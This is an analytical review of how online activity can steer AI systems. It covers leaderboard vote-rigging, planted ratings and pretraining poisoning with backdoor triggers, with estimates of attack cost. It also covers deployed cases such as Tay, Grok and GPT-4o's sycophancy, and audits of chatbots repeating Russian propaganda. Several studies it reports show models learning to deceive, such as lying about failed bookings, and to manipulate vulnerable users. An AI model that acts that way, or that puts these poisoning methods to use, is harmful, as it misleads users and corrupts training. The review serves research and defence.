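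In one test, researchers picked a model to promote and added dishonest votes, including votes on pairs that did not involve that model, because a loss for a close rival also helps. Fewer than 2,000 such votes, under 2% of the total, lifted many models by two or three places. With up to 10,000 votes, the largest rise was 20 places, and 23 of the 55 models rose by more than ten. Models ranked just below a group with nearly equal scores were the easiest to move up.

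A dishonest voter has to know which models wrote the two answers, but the site hides the models' names. Fleisig and colleagues could usually recognise models with downloadable weights by their answers, and did better than chance with the others.

Honest votes can also distort the ranking. If a model is unusually good at Hungarian, its supporters can ask everything in Hungarian and vote sincerely. This lifted one model from 33rd place to 18th, and 500 extra comparisons were enough to move some models. Choosing questions by type, such as those requiring creativity or mathematics, gave gains of up to 14 places. A search for false votes would not detect this, because the bias is in the choice of questions. The same problem presumably affects any reward model that a developer trains on whatever users choose to ask.

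Developers can also enter extra models. Adding ten copies of a model that loses to the favoured model but beats its rivals raised the favoured model by up to 15 places, though most gains were between one and seven. Combining extra entries with chosen questions produced the largest gain in the study, 45 places, without any dishonest votes. Only nine models rose by more than ten places in that test.

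Fleisig and colleagues propose a separate defence for each attack. A site could catch dishonest voters by requiring verified logins and looking for people whose votes always help the same model. It could also stop visitors from viewing many comparisons without voting, since skipping lets an attacker wait for the pairs that matter. Grouping similar questions and giving each group equal weight would limit the effect of asking every question in Hungarian.

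Their remedy for extra entries is to replace the ordinary Borda count, in which every step up a voter's list is worth one point, with a *harmonic* version. First place is then worth 1, second place ½, third place ⅓ and so on, so differences near the bottom of the list hardly count. With a ranking adapted from this rule, the largest gain from extra entries fell from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81. Real elections provide some evidence too. Kiribati has used an ordinary Borda count for some elections, and Nauru uses the harmonic version. Political scientists have found tactical voting and tactical nominations in both countries, apparently with far less effect in Nauru.

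The number of votes an attacker needs grows roughly in proportion to the size of the ranking. LMArena's main text ranking has more than five million votes, so two per cent would be about 100,000, on a site that already tries to detect bots. The site's rankings for coding and search are much closer in size to the test data. A leaderboard ranks only finished models, so its votes influence a model's values only if a developer trains on them or uses them to decide which version to release.

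### Ratings from ordinary users

Ratings given inside a chatbot can affect the model more directly. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested what one user could do using only prompts and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Such a user cannot write the chatbot's answers, but can get it to produce a false statement some of the time and give those answers a thumbs-up. If the developer later trains on those ratings, the model changes for everyone.

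Hillel and colleagues ran their main tests on Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with seven billion parameters, and checked the results on the similarly sized Qwen 2.5-7B. They trained the model on 2,000 rated answers, 200 of them from the attacker. Afterwards it chose a false statement about an invented animal in up to 65% of multiple-choice tests, up from 5%. For fake news about the stock market, the rate rose from 34% to about 81%. Ordinary feedback did little to dilute the attack, since 100 planted ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones still gave a rate of 73%. The model's score on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed, so a routine check of its abilities would probably have missed the problem.

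Unlike with multiple-choice questions, the same amounts of planted feedback did not change the model's factual answers when it had to answer open questions in its own words. With 5,000 planted ratings out of 10,000, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. Multiple-choice questions show the model the false statement, which users seldom do, so the open-ended figures are the better guide to what users would see.

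Insecure code was the exception. After training with 200 planted ratings, the model wrote code with a particular security flaw in 60% of open-ended tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to shift a model towards something it already does than to teach it a new claim that contradicts what it has learned. Changing a model's attitude may be more like changing a coding habit than teaching a new fact, because web training data already includes most sides of most arguments. If so, the coding result would be the more worrying one for values, but the experiment included no moral or political questions.

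The setup resembles at least some commercial training, since OpenAI has used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as part of a reward. But the models were small, the ordinary feedback came from a public dataset, and the training used ratings directly, without a separate reward model or any screening for suspicious users. Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they could not test.

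The training method also made a large difference. Most of the tests used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from ratings of single answers. With Direct Preference Optimization, which learns from pairs of answers, the false statement appeared in about 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open ones. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to the KTO results, but the effect looks much weaker.

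User ratings can teach a model to behave badly even without an attacker, as GPT-4o's flattery showed. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, to earn good ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users talked to the chatbot as if to a therapist about temptations such as drug use or theft. Some were "gameable", meaning they would reward the chatbot for encouraging them. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from background details and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Harmful behaviour also emerged in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

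A small number of users could have this effect because people rate only their own conversations. Gameable users were a tiny part of the whole pool, but they supplied all the ratings for conversations with people like themselves. Averaging over all users gives no protection once a model can tell them apart. In the lottery analysis by Wojtowicz and colleagues, 2% of the labels decide about 2% of the answers, but that limit does not protect vulnerable people if those answers all go to them.

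Williams and colleagues note that users might deliberately train a model to behave harmfully with anyone who fits their own profile. An attacker might exploit this by using accounts that imitate a particular group, such as first-time voters, to rate the model's answers. No experiment described here tested this attack, but it would need far fewer accounts than changing the model's answers for everyone.

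This study is more directly about values than most, because it changed which behaviour the model would encourage. In a setting about politics, the model also learned to agree strongly with whatever view the user seemed to hold, however extreme.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in safety data, up to 75% of the training set, barely reduced the harm in the therapy setting, although it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Having another model screen out harmful conversations before training helped more, but it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. In a booking task, for example, the chatbot learned to lie about failed bookings when trained without screening, and to talk users out of booking when trained with it.

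The main weakness of this evidence is that language models played all the users. *Bias Cascade* (2026) gives a reason to be careful about such simulations. In one of its tests, simulated readers voted in turn on a comment about library opening hours, much as real readers did in the experiment by Muchnik and colleagues. Every simulated reader upvoted the comment whatever its starting score, so the planted vote added only its own point. Williams and colleagues argue that their result matters as long as a small minority of real users reward harmful answers, which seems plausible.

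### What 250 documents did

Ratings enter late in a model's training, whereas web pages enter at the first stage, pretraining. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attack on pretraining took roughly the same number of planted documents at every model size they tested. Researchers had tended to assume that an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the pretraining text, which would put the largest models out of reach. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and 100, 250 or 500 planted documents. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every size with 250, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the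 largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

The implanted behaviour was narrow. The model wrote normally until a trigger phrase appeared, and then produced gibberish. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining. In smaller experiments, a trigger made one model switch from English to German and others comply with harmful requests they would normally refuse. None of these experiments was designed to change a belief, an opinion or a value.

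Opinions may well be harder to plant than a response to a trigger phrase. Ordinary text almost never contains the phrase, so the clean data does almost nothing to counteract the planted documents. But training data already includes a great deal of text about a subject like the death penalty, and 250 planted documents would have to compete with all of it.

It is also unclear how long such effects last. After pretraining, developers train a chatbot further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues state that they did not assess whether planted behaviour survives realistic later training and did not demonstrate a complete attack, although *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) cites their 250-document result as evidence that it survives. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, further pretraining on clean text gradually weakened the switch from English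 to German. An earlier study by Zhang and colleagues suggested that the gibberish response survives later training in models of up to seven billion parameters.

### Planted opinions

Few experiments from 2025 or 2026 have tried to plant opinions, and some that refer to beliefs are about facts. The belief shifts in *Layer of Truth* (2025), for example, are changes in factual answers. After further training on false text, one model's answer about what hockey players hit changed from a puck to a ball. When all of the added text was false, the shift appeared after about 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

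The experiment closest to planting an opinion concerns brands. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) wrote short exchanges that favoured one brand over the other in each of three pairs (Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, Pfizer and Moderna). They mixed these into the pretraining text of five small models. Then they measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to a sentence favouring the promoted brand than to the same sentence with the names swapped. Models trained on clean text did so 52% to 55% of the time before instruction tuning, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions. The table gives the change, in percentage points, when planted text made up 0.1% of the total.

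| Model size (parameters) | Change after pretraining | Change remaining after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Instruction tuning removed most of the shift, and more of it in the larger models, although none of the tuning data was meant to counter the planted text. The planted exchanges in these tests had labels showing who was speaking, which a filter could easily spot. When Graf and colleagues left the labels out, so that the text looked more like ordinary comments, the shift after pretraining was about as large, but none of it remained in the largest model after tuning.

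A brand preference is only a rough stand-in for a value. Each planted exchange gave a reason, such as comfort on rough roads or fewer side effects, so the models may have learned claims about cars and vaccines rather than an attitude towards them.

The 250-document result may extend to preferences, at least before instruction tuning. Graf and colleagues set the dose as a share of the training text, but larger models were trained on more text, so models with different doses sometimes received similar amounts of planted material. The 65-million-parameter model at a dose of 0.01% and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% were each trained on a little under 300,000 planted tokens, and their preferences moved by 9.5 and 11.1 points. The larger model was trained on about eleven times as much clean text, which seems to have diluted the effect very little. The comparison is rough, since larger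 models may learn more from each example. Ordinary web text also probably contains far fewer comparisons of Citroën with Renault than arguments about the death penalty.

Planted comments also have to get into the training data. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance of this without posting anything on real sites. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. In copies of such pages they replaced real comments with planted ones, then put the pages through the cleaning steps behind an open training dataset. The software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters for language and quality. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore

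$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013,$$

or about one in 750. Getting 250 documents into the data would take attempts on roughly 190,000 pages. Most of those pages have no comment section, so the attacker would post only about 6,300 comments. These figures leave out any protection against bots that the sites may have, and commercial developers may filter their data differently.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before they train on it. In one test, rewriting removed the signal from trigger-style attacks but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims meant to change beliefs. Planted opinions are harder to remove than gibberish because they look like ordinary writing.

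The 250 trigger documents came to about 420,000 tokens, and a similar amount of planted text shifted preferences. Comments are much shorter than those documents, so an attacker would need far more of them. At the lowest dose, 0.001%, the 1.3-billion-parameter model was trained on about 520,000 planted tokens, equivalent to some 10,000 short comments. That dose moved the model's brand preference by 11.2 points after pretraining, and 2.3 points remained after instruction tuning. At the estimated survival rates, an attacker would have to post about 260,000 comments to get 10,000 into the data.

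## Deployed systems that were steered by online posts

Evidence from deployed systems is less clear than evidence from experiments, and people still disagree about the cause of several well-known cases. In an experiment, researchers decide what to plant and compare the result with an untouched copy of the system, but when a commercial product misbehaves in public, outsiders usually have only screenshots and the company's explanation.

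### What Tay repeated and what it learned

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. Its engineers built it from anonymised public data and lines written by professional comedians, and they expected it to improve as more people talked to it. According to *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016), a study of how users saw the chatbot, Tay could store and search typical exchanges and use them to rank possible replies.

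A few hours after Tay's launch, somebody on the message board 4chan posted a link to its account and urged others to flood it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language. IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) recounts that the trolls relied heavily on a function that made Tay repeat any sentence after the words "repeat after me". Within 16 hours Tay had sent about 96,000 tweets, and Microsoft took it offline. In Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), head of research Peter Lee blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" that had exploited a vulnerability, which he did not name.

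The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) found that many of Tay's nastiest tweets were sentences users had asked it to repeat. Repeating a sentence on request involves no learning. A single user can cause it, and it need not affect what the chatbot tells anyone else.

The evidence that Tay also learned from the trolls is weaker. Both articles rely on the same example, in which a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist and Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". IEEE Spectrum treats this as language Tay had absorbed from the trolls. But Tay's original public data could also have contained all those words, and the reply looks more like scrambled phrases than an opinion. Within 15 hours, Tay also called feminism a "cancer" and wrote "i love feminism now". A program that reuses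 bits of other people's sentences could easily produce both statements without anyone having changed its general attitude.

The attack on Microsoft's chatbot Tay was real, but most of the clear evidence concerns a function that let strangers dictate its tweets. Microsoft's apology does not separate those tweets from ones Tay learned to write, so the popular story that Twitter users taught a chatbot racism in a day rests on a few odd replies. Microsoft's next chatbot, Zo, avoided the problem by refusing to discuss politics or religion, and it left the conversation if a user persisted.

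### Grok and the posts around it

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI (now SpacexAI). When an X user tags it in a thread, it reads the posts there and replies publicly. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July 2025, an xAI update accidentally reactivated some old instructions for these replies. During the 16 hours they were active, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

In one case, a fake persona and a leading question were enough to draw an antisemitic reply from Grok, as Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. A troll account under the name Cindy Steinberg had described children killed by flooding at a Texas summer camp as "future fascists". Grok responded by associating Jewish surnames with "anti-white" activism. When a user asked which historical figure would best deal with the problem, Grok named Hitler.

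xAI's staff investigated with ablations, which means removing parts of the instructions to see which ones cause a behaviour. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the three lines they identified. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Another read: "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." The third asked for engaging, humanlike replies. Together, xAI concluded, these lines led Grok to follow earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have answered responsibly or refused.

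Elon Musk, who owns xAI, put more emphasis on users. On 9 July he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate. Three days later, in a post reproduced by Maginative (2025), he wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the instructions and that "too much garbage" was coming in at the level of the underlying model. The company, however, blamed the instructions and not the underlying language model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*.

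These explanations are partly compatible. An instruction to mirror other people's posts produces extremism only if some of those posts are extremist and the model can imitate them. xAI's explanation has the best support because its staff tested it, although the company's statement included their conclusions but not the data. Musk's remark about compliance cannot fully explain the behavior, since some of the Nazi references were unprompted.

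xAI's published instructions had also changed just before the incident. Fortune (2025) reported that new lines told Grok to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could substantiate them. These were not the lines that xAI later blamed, though they resemble one of them. The two changes came within days of each other, so their timing doesn't show how much each contributed.

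xAI stopped Grok's public replies on the evening of 8 July. Users could still talk to it privately, as Gold notes in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*. The company then removed the old code and published the new instructions. It could do this quickly because the hateful posts had influenced Grok while it was answering, and nobody had to retrain a model to remove them.

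Users who asked the next version, Grok 4, for its surname sometimes got "MechaHitler", because it searched the web and found the meme that the incident had produced. When they asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said on the subject. To stop Grok from following online opinion about itself, xAI added an instruction for questions about Grok's identity, behaviour or preferences. Willison (2025), a programmer's blog, quotes it: "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted".

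Earlier, in June 2025, Musk had asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", to use as training material for Grok. Czopek found many falsehoods among the replies, including a claim that second-hand smoke isn't real. Anyone with an account could answer, so an organised group could have supplied much of the material.

### Changing the instructions from inside

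An employee with access to a chatbot's instructions can steer it without posting anything online. In mid-May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball, animals or taxes. On 15 May xAI attributed this to an "unauthorized modification" of Grok's instructions that told it how to answer on a political topic. Gold reports that the company blamed a "rogue employee". xAI then published the instructions and promised that no employee could change them without review. Three months earlier, another employee had told Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation, and xAI reversed that change after users noticed it.

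Authorised changes can have large effects too. The New York Times put political questions to Grok under successive sets of instructions. According to The Decoder's summary of the results, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions by 11 July 2025, though Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. Without such a comparison, an outsider who sees a chatbot's politics shift could easily mistake the developer's edits for the effect of an online campaign.

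### One tweet from a trusted account

At 1:07 pm on 23 April 2013, someone posted from the hacked Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP) that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Syrian hackers claimed responsibility, according to *Manipulation and abuse on social media* (2015). People retweeted the post about 4,000 times in less than a minute. *Opinion Dynamics and Price Formation* (2014) reports that US share prices fell by about 1% in a couple of minutes and recovered about as fast, and that nobody knows whether the hackers meant to move the market. Estimates of the value that briefly disappeared range from $121 billion to $136.5 billion. The AP quickly confirmed that the tweet was false, according to WatersTechnology's *Post 'Hash Crash,' Social Media Traders Experience Trust Issues*.

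Some trading programs at the time already processed news articles. *Tweet Retreat* (Gandel, 2013) describes services that tagged the words in an article, scored each for how positive or negative it was, and added up the scores. A sentence with "bombing", "White House" and "injured" would presumably score as very negative. One supplier had let trading firms feed tweets into their programs since 2009.

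Sources disagree about whether such a program started the fall. Eric Hunsader of the market research firm Nanex told Gandel that the first high-speed traders reacted 15 seconds after the tweet, whereas most trading algorithms respond within milliseconds. He concluded that people sold first and programs built to follow the market then joined in. Rogow (2013), in *Hoax Shows Growth in Algorithmic Trading*, instead reports that a program searching for words such as "explosion" and "White House" set off the selling. The program might have belonged to a small firm, and two weeks later regulators still had not identified its owner.

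The 15-second delay is evidence against a fast professional system, but perhaps not against the kind of simple program Rogow describes, which one programmer thought a computer science student could write in a day. *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash* argues that the speed of the event and the secrecy around the algorithms make it hard to say what caused it. Both accounts agree that automated traders probably made the fall worse by selling as prices fell.

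One post was enough for the attack to work because it came from a source that people trusted, the AP's verified Twitter account. A system that gave more weight to reputable sources would have been more exposed to this tweet than one that weighted all accounts equally.

Some traders escaped the crash because their programs compared the tweet with other evidence, such as reports from other verified accounts and the locations of related tweets. When nothing confirmed the explosions, the programs stopped trading. This defence works well for an event that many people would witness. It would help much less against a false impression of what the public approves of, because there may be no independent evidence a program could check within seconds.

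### Troll farms in the Facebook feed

The Facebook case lasted much longer and didn't require a stolen account or a faulty instruction. Troll farms, professional groups that coordinate to post provocative and false material, ran pages that did very well under Facebook's engagement-based ranking.

In an internal report of October 2019, Jeff Allen, a data scientist at Facebook, described pages run from Kosovo and Macedonia for mostly American audiences. MIT Technology Review obtained the report and published it in 2021. There were about 15,000 of these pages, according to passages reproduced by the blog Guild of Scientific Troubadours. Together they reached 140 million US users a month, over 40% of the country's population. If they had been a single page, it would have been the largest on Facebook by 40%, according to Salon's *Facebook allowed trolls to reach 140 million Americans a month*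 (2021).

According to the University of Sydney's summary of the findings, troll farms ran all 15 of the most popular Facebook pages aimed at Christian Americans, 10 of the top 15 aimed at Black Americans and 4 of the top 12 aimed at Native Americans. About 75% of the people they reached had never followed any of the pages. Those users saw the posts because Facebook's software put them in their feeds or because other people shared them.

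The published findings include no claim that the troll farms faked clicks. Real Americans may have supplied most of the engagement, in which case Facebook measured their reactions correctly and a search for fake clicks would have found little. The troll farms deceived people about who ran the pages. Facebook's software was still designed to maximise engagement, but the troll farms influenced its estimate of which posts would do that.

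Allen had access to Facebook's own data, so these figures are stronger evidence than an outsider's estimate. But reach normally counts everyone whose screen displayed a post, including people who scrolled past it. The figures show that the troll farms got the ranking software to distribute their material on a huge scale, but they don't show whether it changed anyone's political or moral views.

Allen wrote that Facebook had "not fundamentally changed the way our platform operates" to resist such groups. He left the company the same month, partly because its leaders had "effectively ignored" the research, according to the former employee who supplied the report. Nearly two years later, MIT Technology Review found five of the pages still active.

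### GPT-4o and its honest users

GPT-4o flattered users after OpenAI decided in April 2025 to reward the model for thumbs-up ratings. No attacker caused this. The faulty version was in use for about five days, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users.

The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI wrote that user feedback was "likely amplifying" the shift, but it has not published a test that isolates the effect of the ratings. The case is good evidence that ordinary ratings can help push a model in a bad direction, though it doesn't show how far they would push it on their own.

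Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the update. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the favourable user trials than to these doubts. The trials were supposed to check the training, but they shared its bias towards answers that please people. OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but this did not prevent the problem either.

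The users who gave flattering answers a thumbs-up were presumably sincere, so screening out fake accounts would not have helped. Nobody had to coordinate them, because many people like to hear that they are right. An attacker could exploit such ratings by adding ones that favor what honest users already tend to reward, which should take fewer accounts than working against their preferences. In the laboratory, planted ratings were also better at strengthening a habit the model already had than at teaching it a new claim.

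OpenAI changed both its training and its release process. It wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and said that personality or honesty problems could now block a launch.

### How often this happens

In these five cases, online activity changed the behaviour of deployed systems in several ways. Hateful posts influenced Grok while it composed replies, and troll farms used Facebook's ranking to reach people who had never followed them. Neither required an attacker to alter a model's training. GPT-4o is the clearest case of online opinion changing a model through training, and that opinion was genuine. None of the five cases shows an outside campaign giving a language model a lasting new value.

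We cannot infer from five cases how common such manipulation is. People noticed Tay and Grok because their posts were shocking, and the AP tweet because prices fell within minutes. An attack that made a chatbot slightly more favourable to one side of a tax debate would be harder to notice. The troll farms' reach became public only because somebody leaked a report. We also don't know how many attempts failed, since neither the attackers nor the companies have much reason to publicise them.

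To estimate how often manipulation affects a system's replies, researchers need a random sample of its ordinary output. *Asking Grok* (2026) collected one to study how people use the chatbot in conversations on X. It contains 169,137 pairs of prompts and replies from 7 March to 28 May 2025. If manipulation affected one reply in 10,000, the sample would contain about 17 examples. It could also include replies from a short incident, since any 16-hour period would account for about 1,400 of the sampled replies if Grok's output were steady over those 83 days. The sample ends before the July incident.

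Even a large sample can miss the worst cases. *Asking Grok* had to leave out pairs in which the prompt or the reply was no longer available, for example because somebody had deleted it. Companies also delete posts after an incident, as Microsoft did with Tay's tweets and xAI did with Grok's. To capture such cases, researchers would have to save Grok's replies as they appear, along with the posts it was answering. They would also need some way to tell whether the people behind those posts were working together, since they couldn't determine that from the replies alone.

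## Audits of chatbots for planted propaganda

Outsiders can't see all the text a chatbot draws on, but they can ask it about a planted story and check whether it repeats the story. Several organisations have run such audits since 2024, mostly on Russian propaganda about the war in Ukraine. Much of the debate concerns one group of websites, the Pravda network.

### A news network with very few readers

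The Pravda network started in April 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Viginum, a French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed it in February 2024 and traced it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. By early 2025 the network had about 150 sites aimed at 49 countries, according to *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), a report by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. The sites republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages, and do no reporting of their own.

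The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, counted an average of 20,273 new articles from the network every 48 hours. It put the yearly total at roughly 3.6 million, which it considered an underestimate because its sample left out some of the busiest sites. The articles have very few readers. NewsGuard cites estimates of 955 visitors a month for one of the English-language sites, compared with 14.4 million for the Russian state broadcaster RT. The network's 67 Telegram channels have an average of 43 followers.

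This gap between output and audience is the main reason researchers think the network's articles are meant for machines. Resilience Media adds that the sites are clunky, mistranslated and hard to navigate. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, notes that the English-language site gives web crawlers a directory of its articles, which makes them easy to collect in bulk. In January 2025 John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who produces propaganda in Moscow, told Russian officials that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". The Cipher Brief's *AI summaries are susceptible to manipulation* describes leaked Russian documents with a similar aim.

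There is good evidence that Russian propagandists in general intend to influence chatbots, but weaker evidence that this network does. Many ordinary news sites also publish directories for crawlers, and NewsGuard's report claims only that the Pravda sites spread some of Dougan's stories, not that he runs them. A contractor paid per article would also have reason to produce millions of pages that nobody reads. Search tools and crawlers can find the pages whatever the motive.

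### What the auditors asked

For its March 2025 audit, NewsGuard chose 15 false claims that the network had spread and tested ten chatbots on each claim with three prompts: a neutral question, a question that presented the claim as true, and a prompt designed to elicit misinformation. Some prompts of the third kind included instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards. The chatbots repeated the claim in about 33% of the 450 answers, debunked it in 48% and did neither in 18%. When asked why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Donald Trump's social network, Truth Social, six of the ten chatbots accepted that he had, although no such ban existed.

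NewsGuard scored answers strictly, counting one as misinformation even if it repeated the claim with "a caveat urging caution". The 33% also doesn't measure the network's own influence, since the network copies its stories from other outlets and a chatbot may find them there. Only 56 answers linked to a Pravda article, so at least 95 of the roughly 151 answers that repeated a claim had no such link, partly because two of the chatbots never cite sources. Lawfare reports that a NewsGuard audit in July 2024 found a rate of 31.75% for stories from a different Russian operation.

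In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for using obscure ones designed to evade safety filters, and for treating chatbots as endorsing claims they had flagged. On 22 April 2025 they ran their own test on ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They took five prompts from NewsGuard's report and wrote eight more, five based on very specific Pravda stories and three about broad claims that reputable media had already debunked. Each chatbot answered all 13 prompts four times in Manchester and four times in Bern.

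Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) confirmed a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, but only four used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 false confirmations, while Copilot gave nearly all the Pravda citations. About a third of the answers that cited Pravda without endorsing it could still do harm, because they presented its stories as part of "conflicting reports".

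Other auditors counted citations rather than false claims. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes a test in which the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek 15 questions in five languages about the war. About 18% of the 300 answers cited a source that ISD attributes to the Russian state. The rate was 11% for neutral questions, 18% for slanted ones and 24% for those that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. Only two links led to the Pravda network. ISD's category also includes official Russian channels, which a good answer about peace talks might cite.

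A broader definition of propaganda produces a much higher figure. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a US think tank, found "state-aligned propaganda" in 57% of three chatbots' answers about Ukraine, Gaza and Taiwan. The think tank applies that label to Al Jazeera, which the chatbots cited 52% of the time.

*AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026), published by Euronews in July, describes a study by the British think tank Demos. The researchers took 50 claims, including one that Ukraine was using the bodies of dead soldiers in meat products, from articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary force, founded this fake human rights group. The study did not involve the Pravda network. The researchers questioned five models in English,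 French and German. They collected 3,000 answers, according to *AI Manipulation*, a page by Miller, one of the study's authors.

In 16.6% of these answers, the model endorsed the group's claims or treated its reports as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the topic without revealing that the source was under sanctions, and about 52% rejected the claim in some way. OpenAI objected that the researchers had tested a retired model available only to developers. Some of the other models were small or fairly old, so the best current chatbots may do better.

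*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), published in October by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), tested two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large. Its questions were deliberately difficult, covering topics that Kremlin-aligned sites were promoting and mainstream outlets had barely mentioned. Each model gave 128 answers about contested or false claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral in 71%.

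One question was whether Russia had taken control of the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. GDI says it had not. Mistral's eight answers ranged from finding no evidence to stating the capture as a fact. Claude said that Russia's defence ministry had reported the capture, and added that it could find no independent confirmation. GDI counts even a careful answer like this as a repetition, because it passes on the claim. When Claude repeated a claim, it presented it as true in 28% of answers and flagged or contradicted it in 60%. For Mistral, the figures were 48% and 20%.

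### Why the rates range from 5% to 70%

The audits differ both in what they asked and in what they counted.

| Audit | Questions | What counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false claims, each in three wordings | Repeating the claim, even with a caveat | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 prompts, ten of them on obscure details | Confirming the claim | 5% |
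| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | Broad questions on five aspects of the war | Citing a Russian state-attributed source | 18% |
| Demos, in Nilsson-Julien, July 2026 | 50 claims from one sanctioned group | Endorsing the claim or treating it as legitimate debate | 16.6% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Topics with little or no mainstream coverage | Repeating the claim, even with a caveat | 70% and 71% |

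An audit's overall rate is an average across its questions, so auditors can raise or lower it by changing the mix. In the audit by Alyukov and colleagues, the three prompts about widely debunked claims produced 96 answers, none of which cited a Pravda site. The ten obscure prompts produced 320 answers, of which 34, or about 11%, cited one. GDI asked only about data voids, so a high rate was to be expected.

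But the choice of questions cannot explain the whole difference, because most of the prompts Alyukov and colleagues used were obscure too. Even if all 21 of their false confirmations had come from the five prompts they took from NewsGuard, the rate on those prompts would have been 13%, compared with NewsGuard's 33%. NewsGuard also tested more chatbots, included prompts written to produce misinformation, and counted answers with caveats.

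GDI's figures depend just as much on what counts as a repetition. Claude presented the claim as true in about 20% of all 128 answers, and Mistral in about 34%. These are the figures to compare with the 5%, and they are closer to the 13.5% that Alyukov and colleagues found for Gemini. Some of the remaining gap may be due to the claims themselves, because it is easier to believe that an army has captured a village than that secret laboratories are making biological weapons, the subject of some prompts in the 2025 test.

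All of these rates are also less precise than one would expect from the number of answers. Alyukov and colleagues collected 416 answers from only 13 prompts, and the chatbots usually answered a repeated prompt in much the same way. One more prompt that fooled every chatbot would have raised their 5% rate by about seven percentage points. If GDI asked every question eight times, as it did with the one about Volnoye, its 128 answers came from 16 questions.

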